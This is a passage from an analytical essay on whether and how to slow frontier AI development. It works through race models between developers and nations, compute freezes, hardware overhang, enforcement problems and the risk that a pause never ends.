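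The post's other argument is that there may be less spare computing power now than there will be later. If researchers discovered how to build superintelligence when many chips were idle, they could go from a weak system to a very strong one almost at once. With chips scarce, they would have to build more data centres along the way, which would give people more time with each intermediate system.

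This argument supports an early start only if the time gained during the takeoff is worth more than the time lost before it. Suppose advanced AI could arrive in 2030 with a three-year takeoff or in 2040 with a six-month one. If safety research depends mainly on having capable models to study, the earlier date gives researchers two and a half more years of the most useful work. If it depends mainly on the total time available, they lose seven and a half years overall. A longer takeoff also adds months of state hazard, so the early start is safer only if researchers use the time well.

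### What forecasters think about pace

Forecasts of AI catastrophe don't help much in deciding whether a faster timeline makes it more likely. Gan cites a 2022 estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 percent. Each figure is a single probability, so it doesn't show how much the risk would rise if AI arrived ten years sooner. Comparing forecasters who expect different dates doesn't help either, because they also disagree about many other things.

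Two of the estimates discussed so far do change with the pace of AI development. McAleese guesses that each year of safety research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, while the AI Futures Project guesses that a year or so of well-regulated delay during the takeoff would lower it by 35 points. The figures are compatible if a year of safety research with very capable AI achieves as much as decades of research without it. But neither is a tested forecast, and the gap between them mostly reflects how uncertain the effect of extra time is.

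People who share most of their assumptions can still disagree about pace. Some staff at the AI Futures Project think starting aggressive pacing today would clearly be good, while others expect the effect to be neutral or only slightly good. They disagree partly because they expect the automated coder to arrive at different dates. The value of starting early also depends on how capable AI has to be before it becomes dangerous.

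Even careful risk forecasts for early and late arrival would not fully show whether less time means more danger. Suppose someone gives a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if advanced AI arrives in 2028 and 15 percent if it arrives in 2045. Part of the difference might come from 17 more years of safety research. But late arrival would also suggest that current methods had failed and that developers had found different ones, which might be easier to control. A government that delayed AI until 2045 would get the extra years of research but not necessarily those methods. To isolate the effect of pace, forecasters would have to assume the same automated coder, built in the same year, and compare the risk of a full-speed takeoff with the risk of one that regulators had deliberately lengthened.

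## How rivalry changes each developer's decision

In most of the calculations so far, a single decision-maker set the pace of AI for everyone. In practice, several companies and at least two governments decide separately. The winner of a race keeps much of the gain, as profit or power, while a catastrophe harms everybody, including developers who stayed out. If one developer stops, another may also build the system instead.

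At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined. He answered, "I think so" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Both men's companies kept developing AI, which can be consistent with supporting a pause that every competitor joins.

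### Two developers

With the same invented values as at the start, the developer who wins the race gains 10, the loser gains nothing, and each loses 100 if there is a catastrophe. Only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, and the risk is the same whoever wins. If both race, each wins half the time.

| What happens | Value to this developer at a 5% risk | Value at a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
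| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only this developer builds | 4.5 | −12 |
| Only the rival builds | −5 | −20 |
| Both race | −0.25 | −16 |

At a 5 percent risk, each developer does better by building, whatever the other does. But if both build, both end up worse off than if neither had, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At a 20 percent risk, the situation becomes a stag hunt, because each developer does better by building only if the other builds too. Two developers who trust each other can then both hold back, since neither would gain by building alone.

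A LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, works out where one game turns into the other. If winning is worth W, a catastrophe costs D and the risk is p, building alone is better than mutual restraint only while (1 − p) × W is larger than p × D. The switch comes at

p = W/(W + D).

That is about 9 percent in the example, and 1 percent if a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good. The post points out that Amodei and Musk have both put the probability of a catastrophe at 10 percent or more. If they also think a catastrophe is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, they should want to stop if everyone else does.

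The worse it is to lose, the more a developer must trust its rival before holding back, though the switch itself doesn't change. In the example, at a 20 percent risk, a developer should hold back if it thinks its rival is less than 75 percent likely to build secretly. If losing were worth −50 instead of zero, as it might be to a government that expects its rival to dominate it, that threshold would fall to a third. Fear of losing therefore doesn't rule out a treaty, but it makes good inspections more important.

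### When a cautious developer should race

Many developers justify racing by saying that someone less careful would otherwise win. Suppose a cautious developer would carry a 5 percent risk at its own pace and is sure that its rival will build regardless. If the cautious developer joins the race, it has an even chance of winning, but both developers hurry, which adds 5 percentage points to the risk of each.

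Let a be the cautious developer's risk, b the rival's, x the risk that hurrying adds and w the cautious developer's chance of winning. If it cares only about whether AI goes well, and not about who wins, it should race when

w × (a + x) + (1 − w) × (b + x) < b, which is the same as b > a + x/w.

The rival's risk must therefore be above 15 percent to justify the cautious developer's entry. If the cautious developer had only a one in four chance of winning, the threshold would be 25 percent. If its entry made nobody hurry, the threshold would be 5 percent.

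For a developer that also wants the prize of 10, the threshold drops from 15 percent to 6 percent. It would race even against a rival almost as careful as itself, and it could still tell the public, and perhaps believe, that it was protecting everyone from a reckless rival.

Developers may also misjudge each other's risk. If each would carry a 5 percent risk but thinks the other's is 20 percent, both join the race. The actual risk is then 10 percent, twice what it would have been if either had stayed out.

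### How much safety the teams give up

The extra 5 points in this example stand for safety work that developers skip to save time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much they would skip. Each of n teams has a random capability between zero and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between zero and one. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability matters more to winning than skipping safety work does.

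A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it and 1 − e to the others, where e measures enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Skipping a small amount of safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which happens one time in n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

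s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n),

or complete safety if that comes to more than one. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Halving the enmity removes the danger entirely.

The next table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ = 2 to show the probability of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
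|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The danger here increases with more teams, more enmity between them, and more knowledge of where they stand. Knowledge adds to the danger because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind gives up safety to stay ahead.

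As an exception, more teams can make the race slightly safer if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. At μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the probability of disaster is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The result about knowledge depends on teams choosing their safety level only once, so no team in the model can see a rival slow down and slow down in response.

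### Why rivals don't wait

In ordinary investment theory, companies should often wait before making an uncertain investment they can't reverse. Suppose a factory costs 100 and will turn out to be worth either 150 or 50, with even odds. A company that builds it today gains nothing on average. If the company waits a year to find out the factory's value, it gains 25 on average, ignoring interest, because it builds only if the value is 150. But if a rival could take the whole market during that year, the gain from waiting would disappear.

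Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies this idea to advanced AI. The first developer to launch is the leader and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

where V is the value of AI that works, π is the probability that it is safe, S is the follower's share of the value, D is what a catastrophe costs each developer, and I is the leader's investment. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π) × D, is the same in both lines. It therefore cancels out when a developer compares leading with following, and leading is better whenever V is above

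I/((1 − 2S) × π).

Suppose AI is 80 percent likely to be safe, a catastrophe causes a loss of 100, the investment is 1 and the follower gains nothing. A developer then prefers to lead if V is above 1.25, but launching has a positive expected value only if V is above 26.25. Tan calls the gap between these values the "suicide region". If V is 10, the leader expects to lose 13 and the follower 20, so both rush to launch. If a catastrophe were twice as bad, they would still rush whenever V was above 1.25, even though launching would have a positive expected value only if V was above 51.25.

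Tan concludes that a bigger catastrophe doesn't deter anyone, but this follows only if somebody is going to launch anyway. If neither developer launches, both get zero, which is better than −13. Tan contrasts AI with a nuclear standoff, where holding back keeps the peace and the prospect of a worse war is therefore a stronger deterrent. In a 2025 RAND paper, Abraham, Kavner and Moon find that mutual restraint can last if the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that they model the choice before a race begins, while he models a race already under way. The prospect of shared ruin can therefore restore restraint, but only among developers who expect their rivals to hold back too.

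A developer that thinks it is safer than its rival has even more reason to rush. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". It equals D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety, so it grows with how bad the developer thinks a catastrophe would be. In the example, a developer that considers itself one percentage point safer gets a premium of 1, which covers the whole investment, so it would launch first even if the AI were worth nothing.

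Tan suggests making developers post a deposit, which they would lose if they launched without an independent safety certificate. To make their choices match what is best for both developers together, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe, which nobody could pay. But a smaller deposit can stop the rush. In his equation, developers lose the deposit only if the AI turns out to be misaligned, and at a value of 10, a deposit of 35 would be enough. If they lost it after any uncertified launch, as his description implies, 7 would be enough.

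Sharing the prize works less well when the follower's share is small. Giving the follower a quarter of the value raises the threshold for rushing only from 1.25 to 2.5. Preventing a rush at a value of 10 would require giving the follower almost 44 percent.

### What developers can see of each other

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance at full speed until they decide to stop for good, and each can respond when the other stops. Suppose another year of progress would raise a firm's profits by 10 percent if its rival stopped. If the danger is 5 percent a year, the firm continues whatever its rival does. If the danger is 15 percent a year, the firm wants to stop, but only if its rival also stops.

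When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by the time the danger outweighs the gain in profit. The first to stop knows that the other will notice and will then have no reason to continue alone. When each firm learns slowly enough that the other has stopped, racing until disaster can also be stable. If each firm strongly suspects that the other is a fanatic who will never stop, racing until disaster is the only stable outcome.

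Transparency helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms learn who has stopped. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, but in their model teams learn who is ahead. Inspections that quickly confirmed a halt could therefore make it last, while those that revealed only how close the race was could do harm. However, faster detection also tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

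*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down, pause and restart while safety research advances at a fixed speed. The danger arises only when capabilities get ahead of safety. Firms race when the danger is low and keep pace with safety when it is high, even without a government forcing them to. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can be stable. Faster safety progress and more patient firms favour pacing, while hidden progress inside firms makes it harder to sustain.

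These firms care only about profit, so a risk they consider low may be enormous for everyone else. Suppose racing raises both firms' profits by 20 percent a year, and safety advances at half the speed of a race. Slowing to that speed would lower their profit growth by ten percentage points. Both firms would therefore earn more by racing as long as the risk of a disaster that ended their profits stayed below 10 percent a year. If that disaster were human extinction, hardly anyone else would accept a risk of almost 10 percent a year in exchange for the extra growth.

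### More companies, and one that slows alone

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. Beyond a critical market size, they race even though reaching advanced AI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm even if it had left the market, so it may as well try to win.

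Restricting computing power doesn't always help in this model. When there are few firms, giving them more resources can make AI safer because they spend some of the extra on safety. A more hopeful result is that a firm that convincingly commits to caution can lead its rivals to slow down too.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how much one laboratory's restraint might achieve. He extends his model of the takeoff period to three competing laboratories and again assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. In this model, each laboratory bears only a third of the danger it adds, and arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize.

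| Who slows down | Share of computing power for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% at all three | 75% |
| One laboratory, moderately | 10% at one, 46% at the others | 68% |
| One laboratory, almost completely | 0.06% at one, 35% at the others | 57% |
| All three, almost completely | 0.06% at all three | 6% |

Gan stresses that one laboratory acting alone achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. Still, 18 percentage points is a very large reduction, and it contradicts the claim that stopping alone achieves nothing. The reduction comes partly from the other laboratories slowing down and partly from having one fewer dangerous project. But according to Gan's formula, nearly stopping would cut the laboratory's chance of winning from a third to about 1 percent, while moderate restraint would leave it at about 19 percent.

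Gan's numbers are illustrative rather than measured. He assumes racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research and sets the strength of competition to produce that result. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a shared rule lowers it to about 4 percent.

In the model, the race could also end if every laboratory published its capability findings at once, because nobody could get ahead and all of them would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. But real publication comes with delays and omissions, and it would also help foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out.

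### Whether "they will build it anyway"

This argument is much stronger for a single company than for a country. As Amodei says, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that stops for a year will probably lose its lead. The AI Futures Project thinks that American rules could add a year or so before China catches up. Neither figure is precise, but if both are roughly right, the United States could use most of that year for safety without letting China get ahead.

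Uncertainty about the size of the American lead is a reason for a shorter pause. Suppose the risk from an American system is 20 percent today, 15 percent after six months of safety work and 10 percent after a year, while a Chinese system would carry a 40 percent risk. If the lead is equally likely to be seven months or 17, a one-year pause has an even chance of letting China launch first. The average risk is then 25 percent, higher than the 20 percent from launching now. A six-month pause would end before China could launch in either case, so the risk would be 15 percent.

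The argument also assumes that rivals would be just as fast if the leader stopped. Some people reply that slowing American laboratories would slow China too, because Chinese developers copy from them. This is only partly true, because a follower can keep copying existing methods until it catches up, especially if it can start from open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Suppose China is a year behind the United States and normally advances at the same speed, but gets half its progress from copying. Suppose also that dangerous systems are one year of progress beyond the American frontier. If the United States continues, they arrive in a year. If it stops, they arrive in three, because China needs one year to catch up and two more to go further with no one to copy. Even if China copied nothing, they would take two years. Stopping could therefore cause a useful delay even if China would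 build the systems anyway, though the United States would no longer be the one building them.

A government might accept that trade if it thought the other side was about as careful as itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could instead come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind seems worse. According to the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, Washington and Beijing are already in Tan's suicide region, where both know the technology is unsafe but fear each other more. This is an interpretation of their behavior, and neither government has said it sees the choice this way.

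### What governments and companies have done

The Trump administration, which rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, has cited the danger of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate AI. The Global Times was also hostile to his plan. But Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech, which is some evidence that Beijing takes the shared danger seriously.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so Gan expects it to leave the race unchanged. In his model, raising every laboratory's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power lowers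 the risk only from 75 to 54 percent, partly because the laboratories respond by racing faster.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This protects Anthropic from losing its place to a less careful company. But when the leading companies are only months apart, that condition may rarely be met, and if each of them adopted it, none would stop first. Anthropic also gave up the kind of commitment that, in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, can persuade rivals to slow down. It later decided on its own to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, so it is still willing to accept a short delay.

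The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. After a summit between Trump and Xi in September, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reports in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Talks like these don't slow either country down, but they could help each side learn whether the other is worried enough to stop. That matters in a stag hunt, where stopping is the better choice only if the other side stops too.

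## Whether a delay would deliver usable time

Even if rival governments agreed to stop, the halt would help only if it lasted and researchers could use the extra time. Bostrom, whose models often favour a short pause, lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond postponing AI's benefits.

In some scenarios, an attempted delay hardly slows AI development, which continues in secret or moves to less careful companies and less cooperative states. A law that exempts national security could push development into military projects, where outsiders see less and safety work may be less competent. Countries that sign a treaty could cheat, or come into conflict over suspected cheating. Badly written rules could keep companies busy with paperwork that does nothing to reduce the real danger.

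If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse the next one. If campaigners warn of a catastrophe that doesn't arrive, they lose credibility, which also makes a later pause harder. Even a pause that works could cause a recession, expose people for longer to the misuse of existing AI, or need enforcement strong enough to push politics toward totalitarianism.

Bostrom finds these failures plausible but doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. They are unlikely to all happen together, since a treaty too weak to stop cheating would hardly produce a global police state. One reader replied that much of the list describes failed pauses, and that failing to get a pause is no argument for going faster. That is true, but a failed attempt can still leave people worse off than no attempt. Suppose a campaign has a 30 percent chance of producing a pause that cuts the probability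 of catastrophe by 8 percentage points. The campaign is worth trying only if failure would raise that probability by less than about 3.4 points.

The danger also depends on who pauses. Bostrom is most favourable to a voluntary pause by the leading developer, because it needs no new enforcement agency and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer but may outlive its purpose. An international ban leaves fewer places for development to continue, but for the same reason it is the most likely to become permanent. He also sees room for a smaller measure if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced. Both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle.

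In an early case against a pause, the 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that alignment researchers learn by testing ideas on the leading models, so a pause would slow them down too. She also expected a pause to move development to countries with weaker rules and to end in a sudden jump in capability. Governments didn't pause AI, but her first point looks right about 2023. The agents that corrected other models' bad behaviour in August 2026 ran on a model far more capable than any available in 2023, and Amodei now gives much the same reason for thinking a pause that year made little sense. The point is weaker today, because a halt to new training would leave researchers with very capable models to study.

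### A sudden jump afterwards

Belrose's worry about a jump rests on the idea of hardware overhang. The forum post *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* explains it with a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities, which governments then lift completely. Chipmakers keep improving their chips during the ban. When it ends, developers can train models with much more computing power than anyone used before, and capabilities could rise extremely fast until they return to their old trend. That would leave little time to study each intermediate system.

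The size of the jump when a ban ends depends on whether companies keep buying chips during it. Suppose the computing power used to train the largest models normally grows fivefold a year, while a fixed budget buys 40 percent more computing power each year. If budgets stay flat during a five-year ban, the largest possible training run grows about 5.4-fold, or about one year's normal growth. If companies keep building data centres at the old pace, it grows more than 3,000-fold, and five years' growth becomes available at once when the ban ends.

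AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* says that a limit on computing power would cause faster progress later only under two conditions. First, the limit must end suddenly or developers must evade it. Second, developers must then be able to catch up most of the way to where they would have been without it. A government could avoid a sudden end by raising the limit in steps. If it let the largest training runs grow at most fivefold a year, computing power would grow at its old rate again, but from a later start. This works only while the government can still enforce a limit, so a sudden jump in progress is most dangerous when enforcement breaks down.

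History offers little support for the worry that a delay would end in a sudden jump in progress. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked for such jumps in other fields and found no clear case. Commenters on the post mention two partial ones, land speed records and perhaps the American navy between the world wars, though not the navies of the other great powers. This is weak evidence about AI, because people have rarely halted a valuable technology while the equipment it needs kept improving quickly.

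### What a freeze on computing power would buy

Governments may find it easier to freeze computing power than to stop research. Developers would then have to rely on better algorithms, which reach the same capability with less computing power. Suppose computing power normally multiplies by c each year, better algorithms multiply its effect by a, and dangerous AI is T years away. Developers still need a combined gain of (c × a)^T. If algorithms have to supply all of it, the delay is

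T × ln c / ln a.

With c = 5 and a = 3, the combined gain is 15-fold a year, or about 760,000-fold over five years. Algorithms alone would take 12.3 years to achieve that, so the freeze gains 7.3 years. The table shows the same calculation for other rates and for a shorter timeline.

| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Time gained if dangerous AI is five years away | Time gained if it is two years away |
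|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 13.7 years | 5.5 years |
| 3-fold | 7.3 years | 2.9 years |
| 6-fold | 4.5 years | 1.8 years |

The range is realistic. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, efficiency rises 2.8-fold a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. AI that speeds up research could raise the rate further.

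A faster timeline can therefore reduce the value of a freeze in two ways. The freeze has less remaining time to extend, and if AI-assisted research is the reason for the faster timeline, algorithms improve more quickly during the freeze. Together these could shrink the gain from 7.3 years to 1.8. If the probability of catastrophe when advanced AI arrives would otherwise be 20 percent, and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, 7.3 extra years would bring it below 10 percent, but 1.8 years only to about 17. A government that waits three of the five years to impose the freeze also loses 4.4 years of delay, though researchers may learn more from each of the years that remain.

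A partial limit on computing power would add much less time. If computing power doubled each year instead of growing fivefold, and algorithms improved threefold a year, a two-year timeline would become a three-year one.

These figures all assume that algorithms improve at the same speed whether or not computing power grows, which is doubtful. Researchers use a lot of computing power to test new ideas, and Carlsmith expects progress to slow if a pause leaves them with less of it. If the yearly gain from better algorithms fell from threefold to twofold, a freeze starting two years before dangerous AI was due would delay it by 5.8 years instead of 2.9.

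A shortage of computing power could also make developers more inventive. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* suggests that they have neglected efficiency because they are concentrating on using as much computing power as they can get. If a freeze raised the yearly gain to fourfold, it would provide only 1.9 years. The post's author is sceptical of the commenter's suggestion, and struggles to explain why laboratories would look for better algorithms only when they couldn't scale up. This scepticism seems right, since a company that halves the computing power it needs can already save a lot of money or train a better model.

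A government could also try to slow algorithmic progress directly. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends limiting the computing power that companies use for internal research, and argues that bans on data centres and six-month training pauses have significant drawbacks. The AI Futures Project's rule that leaves 5 percent of computing power for improving models would work similarly.

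Developers who ignore the freeze are a bigger problem. To match the leaders, a rival with a tenth of their computing power would need better algorithms to halve its computing requirements about 3.3 times. Carlsmith calculates that, at eight months per halving, this would take a little over two years if the leaders had stopped completely. A rival with a hundredth of their computing power would need about four and a half years. If automated research doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, those times would fall to about 13 months and a little over two years. But a secret project would need the leaders' latest algorithms to start from, and it would have little computing power for experiments.

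### Whether investment would recover

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) fears that AI might never recover from a pause. The essay attributes progress to chips, which improve over the long run, and to investment, which is currently growing very fast. It claims that progress stops looking exponential after adjusting for the amount invested. It argues that investors follow momentum and scare easily, so a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a long period with little funding, in which only better chips would drive progress. The essay considers never building superintelligence worse than even a moderate existential risk.

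The argument about an AI winter and the one about hardware overhang weaken each other. If investors leave, companies buy few new chips during the pause, and the jump in AI capabilities afterwards is small. The jump could be large if investors keep paying for data centres, but then there is no AI winter.

A winter would also probably delay advanced AI rather than prevent it. Suppose AI is two years away at the 15-fold yearly gain used above. If budgets stop growing, chips still improve by 40 percent a year and algorithms threefold, so the remaining progress takes 3.8 years. If the winter also cuts the yearly gain from algorithms to 1.5-fold, the remaining progress takes 7.3 years. Both figures hold only if companies keep spending as much on their largest models as they do now. If they cut their budgets, the delay would be longer, and safety researchers would probably lose funding too.

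The Jakarta Post's *What if the AI boom goes into reverse?* (2026) reports that American technology investment fell by 5 percent after the booms that ended in 1962 and 1969, and by 18.6 percent over two years after the dotcom bubble burst in 2000. Annual investment is now about 70 percent above its inflation-adjusted dotcom peak, so even that crash did not end the growth of technology. But these figures cover all technology equipment and software. Funding for AI alone could fall much further and stay low for longer, as it did in earlier AI winters.

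The same article estimates that a 5 percent drop in American technology investment would lower economic output in the United States, the United Kingdom and the eurozone by up to one percentage point in the following year. That loss is small compared with the risks in this debate. At Jones's value of $10 million for an American life, avoiding a loss of 1 percent of a year's income would justify accepting less than 0.01 percentage points of extra risk of death. A full crash would do much more damage.

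Investors may not be as nervous as the essay supposes. Ma (2026), in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, reports a Wall Street veteran's view that slower growth could extend the boom. The veteran was talking about markets, not a pause for safety, but his view gives some reason to doubt that any slowdown must end in an AI winter.

### How long governments could keep it up

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, shares many of these worries and still wants governments to prepare for a slowdown. He argues that safety work takes time, and that anyone who admits humanity might need to slow down to survive, but refuses to slow down, is in effect planning to die if a slowdown proves necessary.

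Carlsmith thinks a delay of at least a few years would probably be worthwhile if every country could slow down and restart rationally. The delay would only have to lower the risk by 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year, roughly the range of break-even risks in the simple model. He criticises people who would maintain a pause until someone can formally prove that AI is safe, because other dangers accumulate in the meantime.

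Carlsmith's hopes for enforcing a delay rest on controlling advanced chips. Their supply depends on a few companies, such as ASML, which makes the machines that print them, and TSMC, which manufactures them. Large data centres also use so much power that they are hard to hide. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident of preventing potentially world-ending AI for at least a few years, but he is much less hopeful about decades.

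Limits on computing power would have to tighten as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the permitted computing power must fall by two-thirds each year to keep capabilities where they are. At that rate, the cap of 10^24 operations in Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21 after five years. The 16 H100 chips that the draft leaves uninspected could carry out a forbidden training run of that size in a week or two. The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, but compliance with that restriction is much harder to verify.

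Inspectors can count chips, but verifying that nobody in another country is working on algorithms would require very intrusive surveillance. Carlsmith finds such surveillance scarier than anything needed to control chips. He also worries that an international slowdown would concentrate power over AI in fewer hands, or let authoritarian states gain ground.

The time may also be hard to use well. If the agreement only forbids new models, researchers may be unable to do some of the safety work that the delay is for. If it allows that work and lets an international body approve the next model, member countries may have to share secret algorithms. Carlsmith would still include both the safety work and the approval process, because he doubts that a complete halt could last for decades. He wants developers to meet a safety standard at each new level of capability, instead of stopping once and then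 racing again. That would also reduce the danger of a sudden jump, because built-up progress would not all be released at once.

Carlsmith thinks attitudes could change quickly as AI begins to affect people's lives, even though such an agreement may look politically impossible. He cites Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the Allies, who mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. The example shows that countries can make an enormous effort, but the Allies could see their enemy, and many officials still doubt that the danger from AI is real.

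There are some signs of change. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez reports several proposals in the US Congress to slow the most advanced AI or ban automated AI research, and says that Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let independent evaluators see what they are doing. She is trying to persuade her podcast listeners to work on AI safety, so she has a reason to emphasise progress. The proposals in Congress are also still far from becoming enforceable law.

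### A pause that nobody ends

Some people worry more that a pause would never end than that it would collapse. The forum post *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* says there is a considerable chance that society would impose an indefinite ban in practice, even if nobody formally made it permanent.

Bostrom suggests that a government could postpone a launch each time the date arrived, like a swimmer who has decided to enter cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. The people in charge at any given time might also be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades, and by then a new group with the same preference could have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent repeated postponement unless a single country or an international body controlled the decision.

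In the simple model, even a small chance of a permanent ban can cancel the benefit of a pause. Suppose a five-year pause would cut the probability of catastrophe from 20 to 12 percent. For the person worried about extinction, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance of it becoming permanent is below about 8.5 percent. For the person counting deaths, the limit is about 5 percent.

But in the simple model, a world that never builds advanced AI is worth nothing, the same as a world in which AI kills everyone. If success is instead worth +10, catastrophe −100 and never building zero, launching now is worth −12 and launching after the five-year pause is worth about −3.3, so a permanent ban would be better than either. A permanent ban is a disaster only for someone who thinks the benefits of AI are large enough to justify the risk that would remain after the pause.

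### Anthropic's delay as a small test

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which tests some of these arguments on a small scale. Nobody outside the company has measured what the extra safety work achieved.

A six-week delay would make little difference unless safety research is very productive. If research removed a tenth of the risk each year, six weeks would lower a 20 percent risk to about 19.8 percent. Under Gan's more favourable assumptions, a six-week pause by all three laboratories in his model at the start of the takeoff would lower the risk from 75 percent to about 71 percent.

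The delay may not set capabilities back by a full six weeks either. If Anthropic's computing power and algorithmic efficiency kept growing at the rates used above, their combined effect would rise by about 37 percent in that time. The company could therefore start a larger training run in January than it could have in November and recover some of the lost time. This would be a small case of hardware overhang, which a limit on the size of the later run would prevent.

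The announcement did not drive investors away, but a six-week delay by one company tests their confidence far less than an industry-wide pause of several years would.

It is too early to know whether rivals gained from the delay. A six-week delay could use up much of a company's lead. But if a competitor releases a better model next year, it will be hard to tell whether the delay was the reason, because companies often overtook one another before anyone paused.
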